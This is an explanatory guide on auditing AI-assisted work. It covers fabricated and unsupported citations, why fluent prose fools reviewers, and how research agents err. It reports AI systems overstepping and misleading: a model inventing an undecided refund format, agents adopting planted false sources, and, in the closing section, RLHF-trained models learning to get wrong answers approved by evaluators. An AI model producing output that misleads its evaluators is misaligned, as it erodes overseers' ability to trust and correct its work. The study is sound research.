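# How to audit AI-assisted work and separate the human's contribution from the model's

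## What a reviewer of AI-assisted work needs to find out

AI-assisted work is any report, paper, review, program or proof that a person and a language model made together, in whatever proportion. A language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that is trained on a very large body of text and responds to text with text. The user's request is the prompt, and the record of a session's prompts and replies is its transcript. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It searches, opens files, runs code and uses the results to decide what to do next until the task is finished, sometimes for hours with little further input from the user. The reviewer is anyone who has to judge the finished work without having made it, such as an editor, a referee, a manager, a teacher or a colleague reading code. Reviewers often have to do this without a transcript.

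Suppose an analyst at a city transport authority writes a 150-word note arguing that the authority should lease electric buses rather than buy them, because battery prices are falling and nobody in its workshop is trained to service the buses. She adds that the board meets in two weeks and that the board memo should say something about range in winter. She gives the note to a language model and asks it to write the memo. The next morning she hands in 12 well-written pages with 60 factual claims and 40 citations. Her manager has one afternoon to decide whether the memo can go to the board.

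### Four questions instead of one

The manager learns little by asking who wrote the work. The true answer, "mostly the model", would be the same whether the analyst had spent a week arguing with the model over every page or had never scrolled past the first. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026), by Hadari and Koberda, recounts how one of the two ran into this problem in late September 2026, after a journal had asked for a brief opinion on a paper by a prominent author. A line at the bottom of the paper disclosed that AI had helped to prepare it, but the line was too vague to show how. The author might have typed in an idea, let a model develop it and write it up, and then read the result line by line, or the model might have done much less.

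What the referee and the manager want to know comes to four things:

- Who chose the words?
- Who had the ideas, meaning the claims and arguments that the words express?
- Who made the decisions about what the work should recommend, include and leave out?
- Who checked the result?

People easily confuse having an idea with making a decision. A model can suggest five possible lease terms, but somebody still has to pick one or leave the draft's term in place without noticing it. In the memo, the model wrote nearly all the words, but the recommendation to lease and the two reasons for it came from the analyst. Page 9, however, assumes an eight-year lease, which was not in her note, and only she knows whether anyone has opened the 40 cited sources.

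In *Your Claude Wrote a Spec. My Claude TLDR'd It*, the software engineer Smith describes a real case like the page 9 example. Smith was building a tool for a support team, and one of the tool's functions was to submit credit card refunds. The company's data systems depended on a specific refund format, but Claude, the model Smith was using, made up a different one on page 12 of a 20-page implementation plan. It looked plausible enough that nobody questioned it. Test refunds went out in the invented format, and the data team had to clean up the broken records. Smith had set out to build the tool, but Claude had supplied both the plan's wording and the refund format, which no person had decided on or checked.

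The answers can differ just as much when the work is excellent. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so he can have typed hardly any of it himself. He chose the problem, and both he and Claude contributed ideas. By his account, he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and Claude then supplied steps that he had not foreseen. Other people checked the proof by computer. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files and running the proof through two independently written checkers, with no errors, by the day after the announcement.

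Words and ideas are harder to separate than the list suggests. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, and asked for several kinds of revision. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, the models changed the meaning. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps" America was not ready. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the first claim, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps". The models were small and fast, and better ones may well make fewer such changes. Still, an analyst's statement that she "only used AI for the wording" does not establish whose ideas are on the page.

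### What makes a work product auditable

A reviewer who cannot get answers from the author has to get them from the work, and some work makes this much easier. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) defines auditability for research agents, which search the literature, run experiments and write up the findings. Such an agent is auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them (E<sub>verify</sub> ≪ E<sub>generate</sub>), using only the output, a structured record that links claims to evidence, and the cited sources. If they have to rerun the experiments or reconstruct the reasoning from logs, the agent is not auditable. The same condition on effort applies to any work product.

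Taken literally, this is nearly impossible for the memo. Suppose the model needed ten minutes to write it and the manager needs five minutes to open a source and compare it with a claim. Checking sixty claims then takes five hours, and better links to the sources won't reduce that to well under ten minutes. It is more practical to compare the effort of checking with the effort of doing the work by hand, as Rasheed and colleagues do when they discuss an actual failure. The AI Scientist, an automated research system from Sakana, reported improved training efficiency from an experiment whose runs had used 23% more computation and taken 18% longer. The evaluators who caught this spent hours in the code and logs, about as long as doing the research themselves would have taken.

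Even by that more lenient standard, auditable work is harder to find now that models can generate text so easily. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that the labour of producing a plausible paper used to keep much unreliable work from reaching referees. The quality of the writing also helped screen out weak work. Terence Tao told Live Science in *Proof by intimidation* that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer too, but "AI has broken that signal." Ma adds that an author who works out an argument knows which claim rests on which evidence, but prose records little of that structure, so every reader has to rebuild it. If a model wrote the text, the author may never have worked out the structure, and then asking her will not help.

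Volume makes this worse. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) argues that if each researcher produces *k* times as many manuscripts and the supply of reviewers stays fixed, the checking time for each manuscript falls to roughly 1/*k*. Longer documents are also harder to check, because the same number of random checks is less likely to find a few false claims among many true ones. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how many claims a reviewer must check at random to keep the same confidence as a document grows. A reviewer who starts at even odds between a sound document and one with two false claims, and who wants to be 80% sure the document is sound after a clean check, must check 5 claims out of 10, but 40 out of 80. The same formula gives 30 claims for the memo, which would take two and a half hours at five minutes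 each. The check would have taken 25 minutes if the analyst had handed in a page with ten claims.

Ma's case rests on argument rather than measurement. Its premise that checking has not become much easier holds better for prose than for mathematics. Rubinstein used Claude Code, a programming agent, to run his checks on those 17 million lines within a day, but no comparable checks exist for a memo about buses.

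### Why it matters who contributed what

People cannot verify most of what others tell them, and they accept much of it on the speaker's word. TsviBT (2025) explains why this is reasonable in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Speakers stake some reputation on what they assert, so listeners can learn whom to trust on which subjects. Listeners can also ask speakers what a term means or which alternatives they rejected. And they can trace a claim to its origin and discover, for example, that two apparently separate accusations started with the same person. TsviBT argues that text from a model gives readers none of this, because nobody is there to lose reputation or answer questions.

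The philosophical paper *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model learns from written testimony but does not gain the standing of a witness, because no speaker takes responsibility for its output. It also predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice more reliably than details such as who said something, where it came from and what counts against it. If that is right, the details a reviewer would ask for are the ones training is more likely to lose.

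*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026), by LessWrong's moderators, draws on an essay by TsviBT and puts its argument in practical terms. A reader may ask an author why she is so confident of a claim, and it is a bad outcome if she has to reply that she did not write that sentence and, on rereading it, is not so confident. The manager could ask the same question about the eight-year lease.

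The researcher Neel Nanda objected in a comment on the moderators' post. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose, and edits the result until he is happy with it. He suggested letting authors declare that they stand by such a piece as much as if they had written it themselves. In principle this seems right. People have long signed letters that others drafted, and a statement is theirs because they have read it, agree with it and will answer for it. One moderator replied that authors, including experienced members, are surprisingly bad at judging whether they stand behind every sentence. That is an impression from running a forum, not a measurement, but Smith's refund plan is a fair example. The argument from testimony is therefore less about who typed the words than about who made the decisions and who did the checking, neither of which a reviewer can see from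 the text.

A second, more practical reason to separate the contributions is that a reviewer who knows who wrote what knows better where to look for mistakes. The open-source project Spectrum (2026) asks contributors to mark any substantial model output for this reason, because people and models "are prone to different kinds of mistakes". In the largest test of this, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C, had models write each one from its short description, and ran automated analysers over both versions. The human code had more of the faults of old, much-revised software, such as tangled control flow and, in C, memory errors. The models' code was about half as long and had more unused parameters, hard-coded passwords and leftover debugging code. A reviewer who looks for excessive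 complexity, as is sensible with human code, would therefore miss much of what is wrong with a model's code.

There is less evidence outside programming. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the specialists associated grammatical errors and missing words with human authors, and took an absence of mistakes as a hint that a model had written the summary. In *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, Tao told The Decoder that errors in the 2025 models' proofs were often subtle but, once found, so stupid that no human would have made them.

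It is uncertain how long this second reason will hold. Most of the models that Improta and colleagues compared are old. When they ran a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 deliberately difficult tasks, its answers had 933 defects and the human versions had 947, of similar kinds. But the analysers flagged a security weakness in 30.2% of Claude's answers and 22.7% of the human ones. A reviewer should treat any list of "typical AI mistakes" as a description of particular models at a particular time.

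### When the content is enough

Many people think it doesn't matter who wrote a proof as long as it is correct. Hadari and Koberda test this view by imagining two identical papers, one written without AI and the other generated entirely by it. They grant that the two contain the same mathematics and that the origin need not change what the paper gives its readers. But they think the papers differ in who deserves credit, who is responsible, and whether anyone engaged with the ideas. Those differences are decisive for a teacher marking an essay, who is judging the student more than the text, but they hardly matter to someone who just wants to use the theorem.

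A commenter under TsviBT's essay used two imaginary posts to show when it matters whether a model wrote something. One consists of a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture, a claim about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one. Anyone with a computer can confirm the refutation, so the post is just as valuable if a model wrote it. The other is a collection of first-person accounts of human rights abuses, gathered from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If a model made up the accounts, the post is worthless, however convincing they sound.

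Only the content matters, then, when the reviewer can check all of it with reasonable effort, as with the Riemann proof. The manager doesn't have time to check the whole memo, so knowing where each part came from helps him decide which parts to check.

The manager's 60 claims also need different kinds of checks. He can check a figure for the fall in battery prices against its source, regardless of who put it there. He may have to take the analyst's word that the workshop has nobody trained to service electric buses, so he needs to know that the claim came from her. No source can settle the question of the eight-year lease, which is whether anyone at the authority wants one.

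## How often AI-written documents make claims their sources do not support

A claim is supported if its cited source confirms it. Documents written with AI contain several kinds of unsupported claims, as well as some supported claims that don't belong in the document. The table lists five defects, from easiest to hardest to notice, and shows how each might look in the memo about electric buses.

| Defect | How it might look in the memo | Who would miss it |
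|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A cited report on battery prices does not exist | A reader who never looks it up |
| Real source that does not support the claim | The link opens a real report about phone batteries | A reader who only checks that the link works |
| Claim stronger than its evidence | The source expects prices to fall if demand holds, and the memo says they will fall | A reader who skims the source |
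| Smoothed-over conflict | Two studies disagree about range in winter, and the memo gives one figure | A reader who opens only the cited source |
| Claim nobody decided to make | The eight-year lease | A reader who checks every source but doesn't know what the analyst wanted |

Researchers have mostly counted invented sources and sources that fail to support a claim, because they can check both without asking the author anything.

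### Invented sources

In a typical case, an AI agent writing an investment report correctly put the software company Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at about $35 billion but cited a press release at a web address that leads nowhere. Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, searched for the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and concluded that the page had never existed.

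How often AI-written documents make claims their sources do not support depends greatly on whether the model looks up its sources. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that all 13 models tested invented citations, at rates from 14% to 95%. The rate was 28% for papers from 2000 and 99% for papers from 2025, as one would expect of models working from memory.

Agents with search tools can do far better. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave three downloadable Chinese models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, unsolved biomedical questions and access to ten research databases. Only 0.7% of the 4,863 citations in their answers pointed to nonexistent records. GLM-5.1 did worst, at about 15%, and most of the records it made up were clinical trial numbers supplied from its training.

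Invented references still appear in papers. For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The share that matched nothing was stable until late 2022, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise since then to language models. By August 2025, the excess over the earlier share was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) and 1.91% on SSRN (social science and law). If the trend held to the end of the year, these four collections took in about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

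Most papers with invented references have only a few. Peer review doesn't remove many of them. In a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of the invented references were still there in the published versions.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a second large count, which Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet*. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

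The two counts show the same trend but very different numbers. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. Different methods probably explain much of the gap. Topaz and colleagues counted individual fabrications, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess, which also includes anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022. But Zhao and colleagues think their figure is too low, because their matching allows for misspelt titles.

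Small flaws in a checking program can easily cause errors larger than rates like these. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own first version, which had reported that 17% of references in surveys of language-model research were invented. A recheck using the papers' source files put the rate at about 0.14%. Jeong's first pass also overcounted fabrications more than tenfold, because it treated temporary database failures as missing records. The evidence that fabricated references have become more common is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

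Counts at individual conferences also show the rise. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with an invented reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent of the three. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which relied on manual verification, found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE, a conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

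Recorded cases of AI-invented material in court filings have started to fall. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It held 2,334 cases in November, when Robert (2026) interviewed him for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by the time of the interview. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

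*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. Charlotin can count only the errors that a court noticed and recorded, so the decline could also mean that the remaining errors are harder to spot.

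### Real sources that do not support the claim

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained made-up quotations. The lawyer responsible admitted revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a correction the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the cases had decided, which can make the errors harder to spot.

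OpenBioRQ describes a case in which a model's claim was roughly right but the source it cited did not support it. Asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, the model wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had remained at about 91%, and cited an article by its PubMed number. That PubMed number belongs to an eye study that doesn't mention vaccines, although the model had named the correct trial in its text.

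Jeong had two models, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, compare each claim with the title and abstract of the paper it cites. The shares of fully and partially supported claims below are based on GLM-5.1's ratings.

| Model that wrote the answer | Real citations | Wrong paper (Opus 4.7) | Wrong paper (GLM-5.1) | Supports the claim partly | Supports the claim fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 7.6% | 13.1% | 45.8% | 41.2% |
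| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 13.0% | 20.2% | 49.9% | 29.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 64.9% | 56.7% | 39.2% | 4.1% |
| All three | 4,649 | 10.6% | 15.9% | 46.7% | 37.4% |

DeepSeek-V4 wrote most of the citations, so the totals largely reflect that model. An abstract may omit something the paper says, but the share of wrong papers was about the same, at 16.1%, when Jeong repeated the test on 149 citations using the full text. A few human checkers without medical training flagged fewer citations than the models did, and no medical experts have yet checked the verdicts.

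If these rates applied to the bus memo, probably none of its 40 citations would be invented. About 15 would support their claims, 19 would partly support them, and four to six would lead to the wrong source.

The best-known commercial models had a similar problem in early 2026. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having them research 130 questions on the web and write reports with citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim only 77% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, 54% for Claude Opus 4.6, 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% for GPT-5.4 and 39% for GPT-5 Mini. Newer models weren't reliably better. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2.

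These percentages probably overstate the problem. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the source may not have been meant to cover. The judging model also had to fail any claim whose support was uncertain.

That can't easily explain what happened when Onweller and colleagues let two of the models search more. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, though the links still worked and led to relevant pages. So a long list of sources is not a sign of careful research. All of these models have successors, which may do better.

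Deep FinResearch Bench covers an older generation of research agents, those that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity offered in 2025. Haque and colleagues had them write reports on 25 large American companies, in the style of two financial firms, and checked each claim against its citation. The cited source lacked the claim in 11% to 19% of cases for three of the agents, but for xAI's Grok in 34% of cases in one style and 46% in the other. In their discussion, Haque and colleagues say that 10–20% of claims could not be verified, which fits the other three agents but not Grok. When links that were dead or too general to check are also counted, the unverified share ranged from 14% for OpenAI's agent to 59% for Grok.

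Numbers were usually less well supported than descriptions. Some dates were also wrong. One report said that the British competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives the date as 3 November.

### Overstatements, hidden conflicts and unchosen claims

One would look for overstatement among the 46.7% of citations that only partly support a claim, although Jeong doesn't say what was missing in each case. Haque and colleagues describe an AI financial report that valued a company's shares at $213 using a single model of its future cash flow, and set a 12-month target of $210 with no indication of how far off it might be. A professional report on a search company gave two values, $175 per share if regulators damaged its business and $266 if it kept its dominance. The AI report's single figure implies more certainty than a forecast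 of this kind can have. Abdulhai and colleagues saw a smaller example when a grammar edit deleted a student's "perhaps".

Conflicts can go unmentioned even within one document. Another of the AI reports gave a bank's assumed revenue growth as 8% a year, but the revenue table in a different section implied 9.9%. Haque and colleagues guess that the agents research sections separately and that nothing forces the results to agree.

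In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when one of their sources is wrong. For 100 research tasks, they wrote realistic documents that argued for a false conclusion and added them to the material the agents could find. An average of 54.7% of reports adopted the false conclusion when such a document was present, compared with none when it was absent. A report counted only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own, so readers would have had little reason to suspect that better evidence pointed the other way.

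The models could identify the documents as false when asked to check them. Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five models all classified as misleading, and three of those models also ran the agents that the documents then misled.

A claim that nobody decided to make can pass every check against its source. Hicks reports that in tests of AI-written legal briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client did not need to give up. The cases cited were real, and only a lawyer who knows the client would see the harm. Smith's invented refund format was also a claim of this kind.

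People sometimes leave a decision to the model without noticing. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk had found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Seven quotations in that version were also invented or misrepresented, and the judge fined him $1,000.

A general rate for unchosen claims would be very hard to produce, because the checker would have to know what each author had wanted.

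### Where in the process the errors enter

Many research agents are teams of agents. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three such open-source systems on 20 research tasks. They took sentences in the final report that lacked proper support and compared each one with the material the orchestrator had received. If the sentence was faithful to that material, they checked the agent that had supplied it, and continued back until they found the source of the error. A model made these comparisons, and its verdicts agreed with those of human annotators on 76% of 50 test sentences.

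An agent could go wrong by writing something its material did not support, which Hirsch and colleagues call a hallucination. It could also rely on material that had no citation, leave out a citation that the material did have, or carry over only some of the citations a sentence needed.

Agents that summarised one document at a time made errors in 1% to 15% of the samples, and agents that combined documents made them much more often. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the researcher agent made errors in 70.8% of its sampled sentences and the orchestrator agent in 30.9%. Even so, 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports came from the orchestrator, because it writes the text that people read and much of the researcher agent's text never reaches the report. In two other systems, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator's share was 52.6% and 100% respectively.

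The type of error seems to depend on the strength of the model. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on the small model gpt-oss-20b, 95% were hallucinations, often an exact statistic attached to a source that doesn't contain it. So when a strong model's citation fails, the agent may well have read a source that supports the claim but failed to cite it correctly, much as the vaccine answer gave the right figure with the wrong citation number. The claim has a fair chance of being true, but the reviewer can't trace it.

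Some unsupported claims are easy to prevent. When Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without a citation, the share of properly supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.6%.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, timing also affected how often agents adopted the false conclusion. They did so in 40.5% of reports when the misleading document was there from the start, in 44.2% when it turned up during the research, and far more often when it arrived just before the final write-up, when little checking remained to be done.

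### How people compare

People make mistakes too, so these rates need to be compared with human error rates. People working without models clearly invent fewer sources. When Zhao and colleagues inspected unmatched references from before ChatGPT, they mostly found formatting problems and works missing from the databases.

Published papers have long contained other kinds of errors. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in 2,500 papers from leading AI venues. GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, most of them minor, and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

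The older papers are a better guide to how many mistakes people make without AI. Papers from the 2018 ICLR conference, which came out years before ChatGPT, averaged 4.1 flagged mistakes. Human experts confirmed 83.2% of the flags they reviewed, and the program caught 60% of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues had planted. A rough correction for false flags and missed mistakes would put the 2018 average between five and six. The average at another conference, NeurIPS, rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, but that doesn't show that AI was responsible, since the field was also growing very fast. More than half of the flagged mistakes were mathematical, so these figures can't be compared with the share of citations that fail to support a claim.

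Haque and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison because they also checked professional analysts' reports. For the first firm, 75.9% of the analysts' claims could be verified, 19.4% could not, and 4.7% appeared to be wrong. For AI reports in the same style, the verified share was 86.0% for OpenAI's agent, 75.6% for Perplexity's, 69.6% for Google's and 53.2% for Grok. The second firm's figures don't add up to 100%, so they are of little use.

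However, the analysts' claims and the agents' claims were checked differently. The analysts rarely gave citations, so a model searched the whole web for anything that supported their claims, while an agent's claim had to appear in the source it cited. This difference favours the analysts, but they also use private data that no web search can find, and some of their apparent errors were only rounding. Others looked like real errors, such as a report that gave CVS's operating income for 2023 as $14.6 billion when the pharmacy company had reported $13.7 billion.

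The comparison therefore favours neither AI nor human writers on whether claims have support. Jeong's study has no human group, so it can't show whether a doctor answering the same questions would have cited the wrong paper less often.

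## Why readers miss errors in well-written text

The manager who reads the bus memo probably won't notice the four to six citations that lead to the wrong source. He may lack the time and knowledge to catch them. Some researchers also blame the quality of the writing. They argue that people tend to believe text that is easy to read, and that readers still trust good prose out of habit. Good prose used to be a weak sign of care because it took effort, but, as Terence Tao said, AI has broken that signal.

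### From easy reading to belief

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz, who showed people true and false statements on a white background, some in black and some in yellow, which is harder to read. People judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and the yellow ones true about half the time. The review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* summarises another experiment, in which people thought rhymed aphorisms were more accurate than unrhymed ones.

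Findings about ink and rhyme may not apply to 12 pages of well-organised prose. Researchers have studied this kind of fluency much less than repetition, which also makes statements seem truer.

The second step comes from the theory of costly signals, which *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies to writing. A signal is trustworthy only if it is too hard to fake. Suppose half of all reports are careful, and that 80% of the careful ones but only 20% of the careless ones are well written. A reader who sees good prose can then be 80% sure that the report is careful. If models make every report well written, the reader can be only 50% sure, the same as before seeing the prose.

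Readers could unlearn the old habit if they found out when it had misled them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this feedback matters. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Those who never learned the answers followed the always-right assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time, which Jones and colleagues treat as no difference.

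Most reviewers are in the second group's position. If the memo's winter range figure is wrong, the manager may not find out until the buses stop running, and by then he will have approved many other memos.

### The Provenance Density study

Zhang and colleagues tested whether readers can tell true text from false when both are well written, and whether showing them evidence helps. They prepared six short academic summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. The fabricated ones contained made-up details, such as a Chinese "Hua Dynasty" and a molecule called "Theanine-B", but matched the true ones in length, tone and scholarly style.

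The 81 participants, all self-described non-experts, each rated one summary per topic from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). They saw one summary as plain text, one under a "Made with AI" banner and one beside a panel that showed how many of the summary's claims had support. Zhang and colleagues call this panel Provenance Density. For a true summary, it might list three sources and show 5 out of 5 claims verified.

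| What readers saw | Mean rating if fabricated | Mean rating if true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 6.28 (silk, matcha) | 5.78 (quantum computing) | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 (quantum computing) | 6.70 (silk, matcha) | 1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims | 3.93 (matcha) | 8.08 (silk, quantum computing) | 4.15 |

With plain text, readers rated the fabrications slightly higher than the true summaries, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). With the panel, the gap was 4.15 points (1.82 standard deviations), which is very large for an experiment of this kind.

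However, Zhang and colleagues knew which summaries they had made up and set the panel to the right answer every time, so the 4.15 points measure what readers would gain from a perfect fact-checker.

They also built a program that could fill in the panel without knowing the answer. A model splits the text into claims, and the program searches the web for each one. Each search result gets a weight *w*, which is the website's reputation multiplied by the cube of the share of the claim's keywords that appear in the result. Reputation is 1 for sites such as Wikipedia, universities and major news organisations, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, and 0.5 for everything else. The program then combines the weights into one score between 0 and 1:

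D = (1 − P) × tanh( ⅕ × Σ<sub>claims</sub> (Σ<sub>sources</sub> w)<sup>1.2</sup> )

To find P, the program has the model answer the same question five times and calculates the share of answer pairs that contradict each other. A model that often contradicts itself gets a low score, no matter how many sources seem to support its answers.

Zhang and colleagues ran the program on 200 answers from GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. Another model judged that 41 of them contained falsehoods. The score's AUC was 0.535, meaning that a randomly chosen false answer would score lower than a randomly chosen sound one 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The web evidence alone had an AUC of 0.470, slightly worse than chance, and the check for contradictions had the highest, at 0.601. Part of the problem is that many web pages repeat popular misconceptions.

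The formula is also weak on long documents because it adds up the evidence for all the claims without dividing by the number of claims. If ten of the memo's 60 claims each had one perfect source and the other 50 had none, the memo would still score 0.96, provided the model's answers were consistent.

So the display works only if it gets correct information from elsewhere, such as from a person who has read the sources. An incorrect display might well do harm. One participant was "more inclined to believe" a passage because it came with a measurement of verified claims, but the experiment never showed anyone a false measurement.

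The result for plain text is also weaker than it looks. The true summary in that condition was always about quantum computing, and the fabricated ones were about silk or matcha. With the banner, the topics were reversed. The quantum computing summary got the lower rating in both conditions, so readers may have found that topic harder to believe. That can't explain the panel's much larger gap, because quantum computing was one of the true topics there. But all the fabricated summaries shown with the panel were about matcha, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment needs repeating with every combination of topic and format.

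### Length, confidence and explanation

Other experiments have tested features of a model's text that might make readers trust it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answer was to be right, given its explanation. For some participants, the study varied how long the explanation was and how certain it sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate.

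The wording about certainty mattered too. A model's internal probabilities give some indication of whether its answer is right, and when Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to those probabilities, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers do pay attention to how a text expresses doubt, but this helps them only if the text expresses doubt where it is more likely to be wrong. The grammar edit that deleted a student's "perhaps" removed this kind of information.

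An explanation can make readers more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with a model's help. They got 78.2% of the questions right when the model gave a correct answer with an explanation but no sources, and only 17.2% when it gave an incorrect answer with an explanation. In both cases, people relied on the model more than when it gave an answer alone.

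In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Not every experiment finds such an effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions and found no evidence that they much affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The match depended more on which of two sets of problems people worked on.

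*Lost Before Translation* (2026) suggests that readers prefer moderately confident text to the most assertive text. The study used ten texts about artificial sweeteners that gave the same facts with different degrees of certainty, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". Each text went through a chain of 100 AI agents, each of which rewrote the previous agent's version. Cautious texts became more assertive and assertive ones more cautious, until nearly all expressed about the same moderate confidence.

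People then read either the originals or the rewritten versions. On a 7-point scale, rewriting raised the credibility ratings of a cautious text from 3.78 to 4.42 and of an assertive one from 3.42 to 4.31. Readers also found the rewritten texts' level of confidence more appropriate, though the rewriting had added no evidence. A reader who watches for exaggeration may therefore accept a memo that sounds reasonable without questioning it. But the originals were strange enough that almost any normal text might have done better. The rewriting also didn't make readers more willing to use sweeteners.

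### Training on human approval

Training may also teach models to be convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters tend to approve wrong answers that sound right, this training could make the model give more of them.

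In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models better at misleading human evaluators. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long stories and the other to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators approved more of their work. To see whether errors had become harder to catch, Wen and colleagues looked at the problems the models got wrong both before and after training.

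| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

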